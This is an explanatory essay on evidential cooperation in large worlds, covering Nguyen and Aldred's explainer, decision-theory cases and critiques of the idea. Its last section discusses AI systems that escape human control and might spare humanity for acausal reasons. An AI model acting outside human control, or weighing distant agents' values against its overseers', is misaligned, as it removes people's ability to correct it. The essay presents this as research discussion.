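# Chi Nguyen on evidential cooperation in large worlds and what it implies for AI

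## Chi Nguyen's explainer and the decision theory it rests on

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal about how to act in a universe with very many agents who can never meet or communicate. Its central claim is that when someone benefits values other than her own, she gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and that some of them are benefiting hers. She doesn't cause them to do this, but if there are enough of them, the good she should expect from them can outweigh what she gave up locally. The idea goes back to Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which called it multiverse-wide superrationality. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred wrote a shorter introduction for newcomers, *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024). (AGIs are artificial general intelligences.) They think ECL could change what people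 who want to do the most good should work on.

The claim is about what one ought to do. When a reader of the explainer on the forum LessWrong suggested that evolved intelligences tend toward such cooperation anyway, Nguyen replied that she was making no claim about whether humans behave this way.

Nguyen studied psychology in Freiburg from 2015 to 2018 and then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford until 2021. Her LessWrong profile also lists a job at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). She did hiring, community building and grantmaking there before turning to independent research. By August 2026 she was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) lists that affiliation for her, Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, although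 the post appeared on the blog of the AI company Anthropic.

The explainer came out on 24 February 2024, followed minutes later by an appendix on physics and other side questions. A companion FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, came out on 28 February. Its writers refer to the explainer as their own and credit Sylvester Kollin with nearly all of the FAQ's section on the case against causal decision theory, the main rival to the theories that ECL needs.

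### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The explainer begins with a game against an exact copy of yourself. You can press one button that gives you $1, or another that gives your copy $2. The copy has the same two buttons. Neither of you sees the other's choice beforehand, you will never interact again, and you care only about your own money.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you $2, copy $2 | you $0, copy $3 |
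| **You defect** | you $3, copy $0 | you $1, copy $1 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends only on what it causes. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. Your choice can't affect *p*, so defecting is worth 1 + 2*p* dollars and cooperating is worth 2*p*. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever *p* is, so two copies that follow CDT both defect and get $1 each.

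Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an act's value depends on what you should expect given that you perform it. Here you need the probability that the copy cooperates if you do and the probability that it cooperates if you don't. Your expected payoff is $2 times the first probability if you cooperate, and $1 plus $2 times the second if you defect. Cooperating is therefore better whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than one half. An exact copy does whatever you do, so the difference is 1, and you get $2 by cooperating or $1 by defecting.

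Nguyen and Aldred call whatever produces this gap *acausal influence*, and an evidentialist measures it by the size of the gap. The influence comes in degrees and applies to a particular decision rather than to a pair of agents. Nguyen and Aldred then consider a series of possible opponents: a near-copy who differs only in having been given shoes of another colour; near-copies made a day ago and a year ago who have since lived in different surroundings; an identical twin with a slightly different upbringing; a random human; a random biological intelligence, including aliens; and a random intelligent being of any kind, including artificial ones. At each step, your decision and the opponent's provide less evidence about each other.

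Nguyen and Aldred give no numbers for the cases on the list, but the near-copy with the odd shoes surely clears the one-half threshold, and the random human almost surely does not. An evidentialist who thinks her choice shifts a stranger's chance of cooperating by five percentage points should defect against him, as a causalist would. In a two-player game, then, EDT supports cooperation only with someone very similar to oneself.

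Oesterheld uses a twenty-player game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Each player chooses, without communicating, between giving $2 to every other player and keeping $5. An evidentialist does better by cooperating if her cooperating raises the probability that each of the other nineteen cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The threshold keeps falling as the group grows, provided the benefits grow with it. This is why the size of the world matters so much to ECL, and why the explainer's toy model can favour cooperation with a million agents and influences of 0.2 percentage points or less.

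### Other routes to the same choice

EDT is only one way to reach cooperation. Hofstadter's *superrationality* argument is that rational players who face the same problem will reach the same answer, as schoolchildren do in long division. If so, a player who concludes that she should cooperate can expect the others to conclude the same. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision procedures, because only a thought experiment can guarantee that all the players are rational.

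Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses the output of a fixed mathematical function rather than a physical act. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains that in the twin case, if the function's output is "cooperate", both twins cooperate, because both run it. An evidentialist instead cooperates because learning that she had done so would be good news. FDT's support for ECL is less certain than it looks. Nguyen and Aldred concede in their FAQ that FDT has no clear formalisation. Nobody can therefore say exactly how it extends from copies to near-copies, and distant aliens are near-copies at best. Kollin has also argued that FDT may not yield the broad cooperation its supporters want.

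### The case against each theory

Kollin's part of the FAQ tests CDT on several cases, including Betting on the past, which comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Bob has a proposition P written on a slip of paper, and you must take one of two bets on it. Bet 1 wins you $10 if P is true and loses you $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins you $1 if P is true and loses you $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the world's past state was bound to lead you to take Bet 2.

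You cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. So on Ahmed's reading, the causalist must take Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 should be confident that P is false and that she has lost a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet 2 should be confident of winning a dollar.

Causalists have answered in more than one way. Hedden accepts Ahmed's point but separates causal decision theory from *counterfactual* decision theory, on which you consider what would be the case if you acted. He defends the second partly because it does not lead to Bet 1. Joyce has questioned whether the bet is a genuine decision problem. A reader of the FAQ argued that P amounts to a forecast that you will take Bet 2, and that you cause the forecast to come true by taking it. That does not work as it stands, because P is about the past, so you would have to cause something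 that has already happened. Hedden's reply is harder to dismiss. It gives up causal decision theory's verdict on the bet, but someone could accept it and still deny that a stranger's resemblance to them is a reason to cooperate with the stranger.

CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem is also the more popular one among philosophers. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a smaller, visible prize behind. CDT recommends taking both the box and the visible prize. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both and about 20% favoured taking only the closed box, with decision theorists especially likely to take both. The FAQ accordingly concludes only that the arguments rule out *high* confidence in CDT.

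EDT also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. Susan would like to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because an underlying condition tends to cause both, so that smoking does her no harm. Most people agree that she should smoke. But smoking seems to be evidence that she has the condition, so an evidentialist apparently has to tell her to abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't change whether she has it.

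The usual reply is the *tickle defence*. If the condition leads people to smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to, and Susan can notice that want (the tickle) before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about her lungs. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no sign of rain if you know the sprinkler was on. He adds that the correlation in such medical cases comes from a cause acting on the chooser, while the correlation between twins comes from their running the same reasoning, and that some decision theories treat the two differently. According to the FAQ, the tickle defence does not help EDT in XOR Blackmail, a puzzle in which a truthful predictor's letter seems to make paying a blackmailer good news.

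The tickle defence is also awkward for ECL. If knowing one's own motives can stop a choice from being evidence about cancer, other knowledge might stop it from being evidence about aliens. Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game in which the players reply by postcard, and a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no new evidence about the others, so she defects. The other players have heard much the same thing, and nearly all of them defect for the same reason. Each would have done better if none of them had been told.

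The proposed remedy is *updatelessness*, which means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning certain facts. Oesterheld illustrates it with a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a perfect predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it foresaw that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying seems only to lose you $100, but an updateless agent still pays. By the same logic, she would cooperate despite the postal worker. Nguyen and Aldred think updatelessness strengthens the case for ECL and might help where a distant superintelligence already knows what we have done.

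### A wager for the undecided

For the many readers who will end up unsure which theory is right, the FAQ offers the *evidentialist's wager*, an argument by MacAskill and colleagues. According to this argument, someone unsure what rationality requires should weight each theory's verdict by their confidence in the theory and by how much is at stake if it is true. More is at stake under EDT, because one's choice is then evidence about what every correlated agent does. If you give EDT a 5% chance of being right, and it favours cooperating by 1,000 units while CDT favours defecting by one, the weighted value is 50 units for cooperating and 0.95 for defecting.

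The arithmetic depends on the assumption that both theories' stakes can be measured on a single scale. The wager also resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. Nguyen and Aldred accept that objection for anyone who is nearly certain of CDT and takes ECL seriously only because of the wager. They reply that such near-certainty is unwarranted, and judging that reply means returning to cases like Ahmed's. The wager may therefore persuade someone who is torn between the theories, but it gives a convinced causalist little reason to act differently.

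A causalist can still justify committing to cooperate with future copies of herself. If she learns today that someone will copy her tonight, she can bind herself now to cooperate tomorrow, which will cause the copies to cooperate too. Oesterheld points out that such a commitment has no effect on agents who already exist elsewhere. It supports at most a weaker form of ECL, between future branches of the universe, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

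### Oesterheld's paper and the explainer

Oesterheld moved Hofstadter's game to the multiverse, by which he means any world with enough agents in it, even a single infinite space. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can either remove a bit more, worth 1 unit to her, or build a society of happy, inventive beings, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value that. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to add to them, but could easily relieve suffering that she doesn't care about. If the two agents reason alike, each does better when they both help each other.

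He then asks how far this should go. Suppose *n* agents make perfectly matching choices but have unrelated goals. Each can produce a benefit *b* for her own values, or a benefit *c* for each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*, so helping is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the population. More radically, it gives no special weight to one's own values.

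Real situations are not so symmetrical. For those, Oesterheld proposes a *compromise utility function*: every cooperating agent, in her own part of the world, maximises the same weighted sum of all their utility functions,

*u\** = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

The form comes from a theorem of John Harsanyi's. Given the standard axioms of expected utility, a compromise must be such a sum if it respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every agent does. The theorem does not determine the weights λ, and would even allow an agent to put all the weight on herself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights. Suppose two agents can each take some amount for themselves or give the other slightly more. If both favour their own values even a little, in some cases both will keep the smaller amount and end up worse off than if both had given. He admits that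 he has no general proof. Choosing a common scale for the agents' utilities raises the same problem as choosing the weights, because multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 doesn't change her behaviour but makes her count a hundred times as much in the sum.

Nguyen and Aldred still recommend Oesterheld's paper above everything else on the subject, and they keep its main argument. Like Oesterheld, they do not take a side among the non-causal theories that support superrationality. They call his section on interventions "a little outdated" but do not say which recommendations they would drop. Oesterheld had recommended cooperation on Earth, moral pluralism, moral reflection and, perhaps most importantly, making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. The explainer's own main proposal, AI systems that cooperate with other value systems, is close to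 the last of these.

Nguyen and Aldred mention the compromise function only as a pointer for further reading. Oesterheld's calculation treats every correlated agent alike, but they separate agents who share your values from agents who do not, because you lose when the first group spends resources on others and gain when the second group does. In place of the compromise function, they use the ratio between your influence on the two groups, which largely determines whether ECL should change anyone's behaviour. CLR's *Overview* of the field, which lists the 2017 paper and much of what followed, describes ECL as not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

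### How ECL differs from acausal trade

In *acausal trade*, two agents who cannot communicate each do something for the other on condition that the other does the same, and each must predict or simulate the other to know whether the condition holds. ECL has no such condition. As Nguyen and Aldred put it, the agent learns from her own act that others are more likely to act the same way. Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017) already had an interlude on distinguishing the two ideas.

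This changes whom one should help. A trader has no reason to benefit a partner who can do nothing in return, but Oesterheld argues that someone practicing ECL may well have one, because her choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help. A trader also needs a good model of her partner, whereas the players in the postcard game lost their reason to cooperate when they learned too much. The boundary between trade and ECL is not perfectly sharp, since an agent who asks whether a distant mind is also reasoning from the correlation has started to model that mind.

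ECL comes closer to *moral trade*, in which parties with different values compromise so that each does better by its own values. The FAQ accepts that description with reservations, because the values need not be moral ones and each party can help only within its own part of the universe. For example, ECL gives us a reason to make green triangles if a distant cooperator thinks it would be funny for our region to contain a lot of them, but we can't help a cooperator who wants to eat ice cream.

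## The argument for cooperation, premise by premise

Someone can accept evidential decision theory and still doubt that distant agents should change what she does. Nguyen and Aldred give three conditions under which ECL tells her to cooperate when she would otherwise have defected:

1. There are very many agents whose values differ from hers.
2. By trying to benefit their values, she can acausally influence them toward trying to benefit hers.
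3. Her values gain more from those agents than they lose through her spending local resources on other things.

The other agents must also expect to gain, because otherwise they have no reason to take part. They must care about what happens in places they can never reach. If all agents had exactly the same values, each should act as though the others didn't exist.

### The toy model

Nguyen and Aldred imagine 1,000,000 agents. You and 9,999 others, 1% of the total, want the same thing, such as utopia. The remaining 990,000 want something you are indifferent to, such as paperclips. Each agent can defect, which produces $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth of value spread evenly over what all the agents want. Your choice raises the probability of each other agent making the same choice by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

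| Money going to your values from | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **about $21** | **about $30** |

Cooperating is the better choice, and almost all of its payoff comes from agents who don't share your values. Each agent who does share them and cooperates when you do produces three cents' worth of utopia instead of a dollar's worth.

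The explainer identifies the ratio between the two influences as a critical quantity but gives no formula for how high it must be. The following derivation is not in the explainer, though it uses only the model's assumptions. Let *N* be the number of agents, *f* the share with your values, *s* your influence on that share and *o* your influence on the others. In a large population your own act is negligible. Defecting then brings your values *sfN* dollars. Each agent who cooperates gives them 3*f* dollars, so cooperating brings 3*f* × [*sfN* + *o*(1 − *f*)*N*]. Cooperating is better when

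*o*/*s* > (1 − 3*f*) / (3(1 − *f*)).

With *f* at 1%, the threshold is about 0.33, and the model's ratio is 0.5. If you halve both influences, cooperating is still worth more, at about $15 compared with $11 for defecting. If you cut only *o*, to 0.0003, the ratio drops to 0.15 and defecting is worth more, at about $21 compared with $10 for cooperating.

The population has to be large for this to hold. Cooperating overtakes defecting at about 94,000 agents with the original influences, and at about 94 million if both influences are a thousand times weaker. A large enough population can therefore make up for weak influence. It can't make up for a ratio that is too low, but larger gains from cooperation can. When few agents share your values, the threshold is close to one divided by the dollars cooperation produces for each dollar forgone, so a ratio of 0.15 would be enough if cooperating produced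 $6.40 instead of $3.

Nguyen and Aldred admit that their model has several limits. It ignores that agents with more diverse values can probably do more for one another, which in some other models reverses the effect of having more agents who share your values. It also assumes that your cooperation makes everyone else more likely to cooperate, even agents whose values are so rare (fewer than about 1,000 adherents, on the model's figures) that they should always defect. And once a third of all agents share your values, cooperating is better on causal grounds alone, which is realistic in some situations and not in others. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023), Lukas Finnveden drops the division into two groups and gives each civilisation its own level of influence.

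### How large the world is

The first condition is the easiest to defend. Nguyen and Aldred describe three ways the world could contain enough agents, and only one of them has to hold. Space may be infinite. Under eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, ours is one bubble among many. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, many of which contain agents. Some of those agents are very similar to us, which gives us more influence over them, but they probably also share our values, which leaves less to gain from cooperating.

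The explainer cites an analysis by Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk that puts the probability that space is exactly flat, and so infinite, at 98.6% or 46.2%, depending on the starting assumptions. Aldred considers these figures contentious because many cosmologists start from assumptions that give exact flatness no probability. Even under those assumptions, he estimates about a 50% chance that space has the kind of curvature that makes it infinite. He and Nguyen disagree about whether a finite universe with no multiverse would have enough agents. They add that someone who is unsure should still focus on the large worlds, since she has more influence there. That seems fair when large worlds are this probable.

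An infinite universe creates another problem. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, the total gain by your values is infinite, and by standard arithmetic it is no larger if each copy gets $10. Cooperating and defecting are then equally good. In the FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred mention possible repairs, such as discounting agents according to the length of the computer program needed to locate them. They say infinity is a problem for everyone and deny that it is especially bad for ECL. But a causalist can avoid the problem in a way ECL's supporters can't, by following an approach of Nick Bostrom's that counts only the changes an act causes. Nguyen and Aldred concede in a footnote that this approach causes particular trouble for ECL.

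### From resemblance to help

Nguyen and Aldred think a stranger's decision could resemble yours because they expect reasoning to converge to some extent. If there is one correct way to reason, good reasoners will approach it, and if there isn't, successful agents will still tend to reason in ways that work. Some of them will cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, generalise from it and arrive at something like ECL. This makes it plausible that some distant agents' decisions are correlated with ours, but it leaves open how many and how strongly.

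Nor do real options come with the label "cooperate". Suppose one person writes an explainer that urges cooperation, while a distant agent adds more varied moral views to an AI's training. Each may have helped the other's values, but it isn't obvious that they made the same decision. The agent you help may also be unable to help you. Nguyen and Aldred deal with both problems through an example with three agents:

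- A can keep $1, or give B $4 by clapping her hands.
- B can keep $1, or give C $5 by whirring her antenna.
- C can keep $2, or give A $7 by stamping her wheel.

No two of them can help each other. But all three know they reason alike, perhaps because they are copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts. A can think of her choice as keeping or giving, and she can expect the others to do the same. C will probably make the same choice as A, so A compares the $1 she gets if both keep with the $7 she gets if both give, and claps. If all three give, they get $7, $4 and $5 instead of $1, $1 and $2.

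The example works because the agents are so similar. By the same calculation as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, A should give if her giving raises the probability that C gives by more than one seventh. The threshold is one quarter for B's influence over A and two fifths for C's influence over B. If every influence were 30 percentage points, C would do better to keep her $2, and A, who can work this out, would have no reason to clap. Cooperation in a circle like this therefore requires that giving be worthwhile even for the least favourably placed member.

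Most agents have far more than two options, and they may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. In the FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred respond by making the decision more abstract. Each agent decides whether to commit to doing its best for the combined values of the agents it does ECL with. Agents who make this commitment have made the same choice, even if they later act differently. This works only if many kinds of agents would naturally think of the commitment, are able to make it, and are in similar enough situations when they consider it. The agents must also settle on a way to combine their values, which Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats as a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Nguyen and Aldred know of unpublished work arguing that the differences in agents' options are severe enough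 to make ECL irrelevant, but their best guess is that the differences are not that severe.

One reader of the FAQ was puzzled that writers sympathetic to ECL had not emphasised this step more, and doubted that people can make the commitment at all. Intending to help many values doesn't make your future self do it. Suppose you later have the chance to do something much better for other values than for your own. You know you never became someone who maximises the combined values, so doing it gives you evidence about agents in similar concrete situations, but not about everyone who once considered the commitment. You could try something cruder, such as joining communities with different values in the hope that your own will shift. That would be a drastic response to a difficult philosophical argument, and the more specific the step, the fewer agents elsewhere face the same decision.

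This objection seems right about people as they are. It is weaker against an updateless agent, who needs no separate act of commitment, and against any agent that can rewrite its own goals. But a human being needs the abstract commitment to connect her choice to those of agents in very different circumstances. Without it, far fewer of them face the same decision as she does.

Another comment under the FAQ points out that adopting ECL can itself break a correlation. If you and a distant agent were alike until you adopted ECL and she did not, your cooperation is now weak evidence about what she will do. Nguyen and Aldred already treat ECL's other practitioners as the agents worth benefiting, as a first approximation. They add that practitioners may fall into separate clusters, with influence only inside each cluster.

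### Small influences and unknown effects

Even where a correlation exists, your influence on any one stranger may be tiny, and multiplying a tiny influence by an enormous population can look like Pascal's mugging. In the FAQ, Nguyen and Aldred say that a small influence could mean two things. You might shift every agent's probability a little, in which case the shifts add up, or you might have a small chance of influencing each agent and no effect otherwise. For the second case, they use an illustration from Oesterheld. If each ball in a box of 1,000,000 has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you can be nearly certain that the box holds quite a few blue balls. The comparison with Pascal's mugging holds only if you probably influence nobody and have a slim chance of influencing everybody.

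The illustration depends on the doubts about ECL being independent from one agent to the next, and some of the main ones are not. If people can't make the abstract commitment, or if agents with different values hardly correlate, that affects your influence on nearly every stranger at once. Nguyen and Aldred's reply still succeeds against anyone who gives ECL's premises a moderate probability, such as one in five, because acting on a chance that large is ordinary prudence. But the reply then depends on the premises being that probable, and a large number of agents can't make up for it if they aren't.

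A different worry is *cluelessness*. In a very large world, your choices may correlate with strange events you know nothing about, which could be good or bad on any scale. Nguyen and Aldred reply in the FAQ that these effects exist whether or not you pay attention to them, so someone who ignores ECL and works on farm animal welfare has them too. Ignoring ECL therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but this doesn't show that deliberate cooperation has better effects than the alternatives, and someone who can't tell whether it does gets no guidance from ECL.

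She might decide to act as if acausal effects didn't exist, since only then does she know what to do. Nguyen and Aldred admit that this objection is specific to ECL, and they reply that a rule of always assuming the world in which one isn't clueless would commit her to many other uncomfortable wagers. That is a good reason to reject the rule, but the original uncertainty remains, and Nguyen and Aldred say they are not experts on it.

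### What there is to gain

Cooperation among distant agents could be worthwhile for much the same reasons as trade on Earth. Nguyen and Aldred list three:

- *Diminishing returns.* Like the two agents in Oesterheld's example, an agent may have little left to gain nearby but much to gain elsewhere.
- *Comparative advantage.* Some agents can produce a thing more cheaply than those who value it most.
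- *Combinability.* One outcome can serve two sets of values at once. The explainer quotes an example of Richard Ngo's, in which a society devoted to individual happiness could add meaningful relationships at little cost, to the benefit of a society elsewhere that cares about relationships above all.

To benefit distant agents, you also need some idea of what they want. Nguyen and Aldred think that people can't work out an alien civilisation's exact values, but can make broad guesses, for instance that agents who think about ECL would rather have more resources than fewer. They expect these guesses to improve with more advanced AI, contact with aliens, or more thought about which values evolution and AI training tend to produce. Your own ignorance matters even if other agents know how to benefit you. If you cooperate only by relying on their knowledge, similar agents are more likely to do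 the same, and agents who expect nothing useful from you have no reason to take part.

The most valuable partners may also be the hardest to influence. Misaligned superintelligences might have the most power to benefit us, but Nguyen and Aldred think we may have little influence over them. Our near-copies in other quantum branches are easier to influence, but they have less power and would mostly do what we want anyway. This makes it risky to estimate gains and influence separately and then multiply the averages.

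### The disputed ratio

Nguyen and Aldred call the size of the influence ratio "highly contested" and a large source of uncertainty about whether ECL should change anyone's actions. They take no joint position on it. Nguyen personally thinks people have enough influence on agents with other values for the ratio to exceed the critical level, but the explainer includes no estimate to support this view.

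In February 2024, Nguyen and Aldred also wrote that they knew of no public critiques of ECL, though a few people had already expressed doubts. In 2021, for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he strongly suspected that efforts of this kind would look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind them was right. At least two full-length critiques have appeared since February 2024, and both bear on the ratio. Nguyen and Aldred don't appear to have published a reply to either.

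The more recent comes from Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). DiGiovanni, who gave feedback on a draft of the explainer, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences.

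In the toy model's terms, DiGiovanni argues for a low ratio. If your influence on agents who share your values were five times your influence on the rest, the ratio would be 0.2 and you should defect, unless cooperating produced more than about $4.80 for each dollar given up. He can still accept that distant agents exist, that evidential decision theory is correct and that strangers' choices correlate with yours to some degree.

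Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* helps to explain why correlation might follow values. ("Cause prio" is the choice of which problems to work on.) Buhler wrote it in June 2023 and posted it later, warning that it overstates his confidence and that a piece by DiGiovanni makes the same case better. He fully accepts that people should in theory engage in ECL, but he doubts whether it should change what they do.

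Buhler argues that two agents' decisions are entangled only if the agents hold compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. He thinks this compatibility is very fragile. Even Alice might form different beliefs from the same fact if she learned it on a different day, in a different mood or from a different person. An agent with a separate origin would have to arrive at all these similarities by coincidence, much as unrelated animals occasionally evolve the same form. Buhler therefore expects most agents entangled with Alice to share her origin, and so roughly her values. He expects any others to have values she can hardly predict.

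Fragility alone does not lower the ratio. If a change of mood can make Alice decide differently, it also weakens her influence on agents who share her values, and weakening both influences equally makes no difference in a large population. Buhler's argument therefore depends on the claim about common origins, which is plausible for near-copies. But many agents who share Alice's values may be aliens who developed those values independently, and she has no obvious reason to be more correlated with them than with agents who don't share her values.

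How much the near-copies matter depends on how common they are. In the toy model, an average influence of 0.002 on the agents who share your values could come from complete influence over 20 near-copies and none over anyone else. With 40 near-copies, the average would be 0.004, the ratio would fall to 0.25, and defecting would yield about $41, against about $31 for cooperating. Near-copies are surely a very small share of the agents in a large universe, but correlations with strangers may be smaller still, and neither Nguyen and Aldred nor their critics give figures to compare the two.

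A supporter of ECL could answer that cooperators need not help every agent. In the toy model, they benefit all million agents, including many whose choices are unaffected by theirs. If they instead helped only agents whose choices match their own, and all of those agents cooperated, each value system in the group would get three times what it gets when all defect, whatever its share of the group. An unfavourable ratio would then no longer count against cooperating, although a group made up mostly of agents like you would mostly want what you already want.

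But to target help in this way, cooperators must know what the correlated agents value, and Buhler considers this the condition least likely to hold. Nguyen and Aldred hope in the FAQ that the agents we can cooperate with have values roughly representative of a larger population, such as all evolved civilisations. Buhler replies that agents with other values become entangled with Alice in only a few unusual ways, which are unlikely to produce a representative sample. If he is right, she would probably spend her resources on the wrong values and get nothing back. His argument is stronger against attempts to serve particular alien values than against acts that would suit almost any values, such as keeping resources available.

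No measurement could settle the ratio, because evidential decision theory uses an agent's own conditional probabilities. Two people with the same evidence can therefore reach different ratios without inconsistency. The FAQ quotes Ahmed's warning not to confuse these probabilities with statistical correlations. Buhler treats entanglement as an objective fact but expects his conclusions to hold even if it is subjective. In that case, he and DiGiovanni have to show that Nguyen's probabilities are unreasonable, and she has to give reasons for them beyond a personal impression.

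The other agents' probabilities matter too. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (2023) looks for a joint policy that every participant expects to gain from. To find one, an agent has to estimate how much influence the others believe they have. A distant evidentialist who thinks her choice is no evidence about what agents with other values will choose will keep her resources for herself, however strongly Nguyen believes the two of them are correlated.

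## What the argument implies for AI design and s-risk

Nguyen and Aldred's main practical conclusion from ECL is that if people build artificial general intelligence at all, they should build it to cooperate with agents that have other values, whether or not it turns out to be aligned (to pursue the goals its makers intended). Humans don't yet know which distant agents they can cooperate with, and Nguyen and Aldred would leave such details to the future. For now, they recommend actions that would suit a broad range of agents. Their leading example is building cooperative AI, and another is taking a more pluralistic attitude to morality.

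### Why an uncontrolled AI might still serve our values

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* describes two ways an AI that had escaped human control could still do some good by human standards. If some distant agents care about the survival of young civilisations, an AI that wants to benefit those agents has a reason to leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone. This works only if those agents would rather the resources went to preserving us than to something else they value. The AI might also trade with alien civilisations and avoid wars with them, which is good if we care about those aliens for their own sake.

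The FAQ adds a third way, which relies on ECL itself. If humanity tries to make its AI cooperative, that is evidence that other civilisations are trying too. Not all of them will succeed, but all can benefit from those that do. Suppose 100 civilisations with different values try and then lose control of their AIs. In 30 cases the AI is cooperative anyway, and splits a tenth of its resources equally among the values of all 100. Each value system then gets the equivalent of 3% of one AI's resources, including those of the 70 civilisations whose attempts failed.

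However, an uncontrolled AI would cooperate only for its own ends. It would have to expect its choice to be evidence about the choices of agents who can serve *its* values, and those agents may be mostly other AIs. Finnveden thinks human decisions are probably weaker evidence about misaligned AIs than about evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and situations differ more from ours. Our values could still benefit if the AI's partners included aligned AIs from civilisations that share our values. Nguyen and Aldred claim that every civilisation in the group benefits, but they describe this as a first approximation.

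The attempt also has to be genuine, because under evidential decision theory a superficial effort is evidence that similar civilisations are making superficial efforts too, and humanity gains little from those.

### Urgency and its price

Nguyen and Aldred think the work may be urgent because humans could lose their chance to influence what AI does about ECL. Developers might build a misaligned AGI, or the people in charge of an obedient AGI might not want it to consider ECL. Developers might also give an AI the right values but fail to protect it from serious errors when it starts reasoning about this unfamiliar subject.

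None of this is urgent if future people and AIs will reach the same conclusions about decision theory whatever anyone does this decade. The FAQ says the argument is most plausible if views on decision theory do not converge. But the explainer relies on some convergence when it argues that strangers' decisions resemble ours. Both claims can be true if many agents converge but any single civilisation might still reach the wrong conclusions. Even so, stronger convergence weakens the case for acting on ECL now, although it improves the case for ECL itself.

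Nguyen and Aldred also suggest committing to ECL early, since an agent's acausal influence may shrink over time. Finnveden worries about people committing too early because they believe they are in a race. He suggests that developers should perhaps steer early AI systems away from such questions until both the systems and humans can handle them better.

The main downside the FAQ acknowledges is that the work might make alignment less likely to succeed. Finnveden doesn't think ECL makes alignment much less important. Even if we should give some weight to the values of misaligned AIs, he would be surprised if a random AI's values deserved more than half the weight of our own. He also finds it very hard to tell which changes to a potentially misaligned AI would do more good than harm.

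### Three guesses about the size of the effect

Three people have put numbers on ECL's importance. All the numbers are guesses, and they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | 1.5–10 times | How much ECL raises the value of broadly helping distant civilisations, compared with helping one's own values |
| Oesterheld | 1.5–5 times | The increase in resources that would be worth as much to his values as acting on ECL |
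| Paul Christiano | 5–10% | The value of learning all the answers about ECL, as a share of the value of learning all the answers about alignment |

Finnveden's multiplier is

1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*,

where *f* is the average overlap between our values and those of a random civilisation, and *b*/*a* is a version of the disputed influence ratio that allows for partial overlap. He gives a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be simple, in which case he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations share them. Otherwise he guesses that the overlap is 10%. This makes *f* about 18%. He feels "pretty clueless" about the ratio and picks one third, which gives a multiplier of about 2.5. He calls these inputs terrible and offers 1.5–10 as the range he would expect to reach after more thought.

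If the ratio were a tenth, the multiplier would be about 1.5, and if it were zero, ECL would add nothing. DiGiovanni's argument that correlation follows shared values therefore lowers the estimate. The multiplier can also be high just because someone cared very little about aliens before ECL. With *f* at 1% and a ratio of one third, the multiplier is 34, but a benefit to a random civilisation is still worth only about a third as much as an equal benefit to one's own values. Finnveden does not estimate what helping distant civilisations was worth before ECL or compare that help with alignment work.

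In conversation, Oesterheld estimated the value of ECL as a whole. He would be indifferent between a universe where everyone in a decision situation like his acts on ECL and one where none of them do, but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times the resources.

Christiano, an alignment researcher, compared two imaginary angels, one who reveals everything relevant to ECL, including how to put it into practice, and one who does the same for alignment. He guessed that an AI built to follow ECL's recommendations might be 20% as good as an aligned AI, with a reasonable chance of being close to 0% or 100%, and that building it might be 20% as tractable. He later said that both figures seemed too low. That suggests his 5–10% estimate is also too low, but the FAQ doesn't give a revised total.

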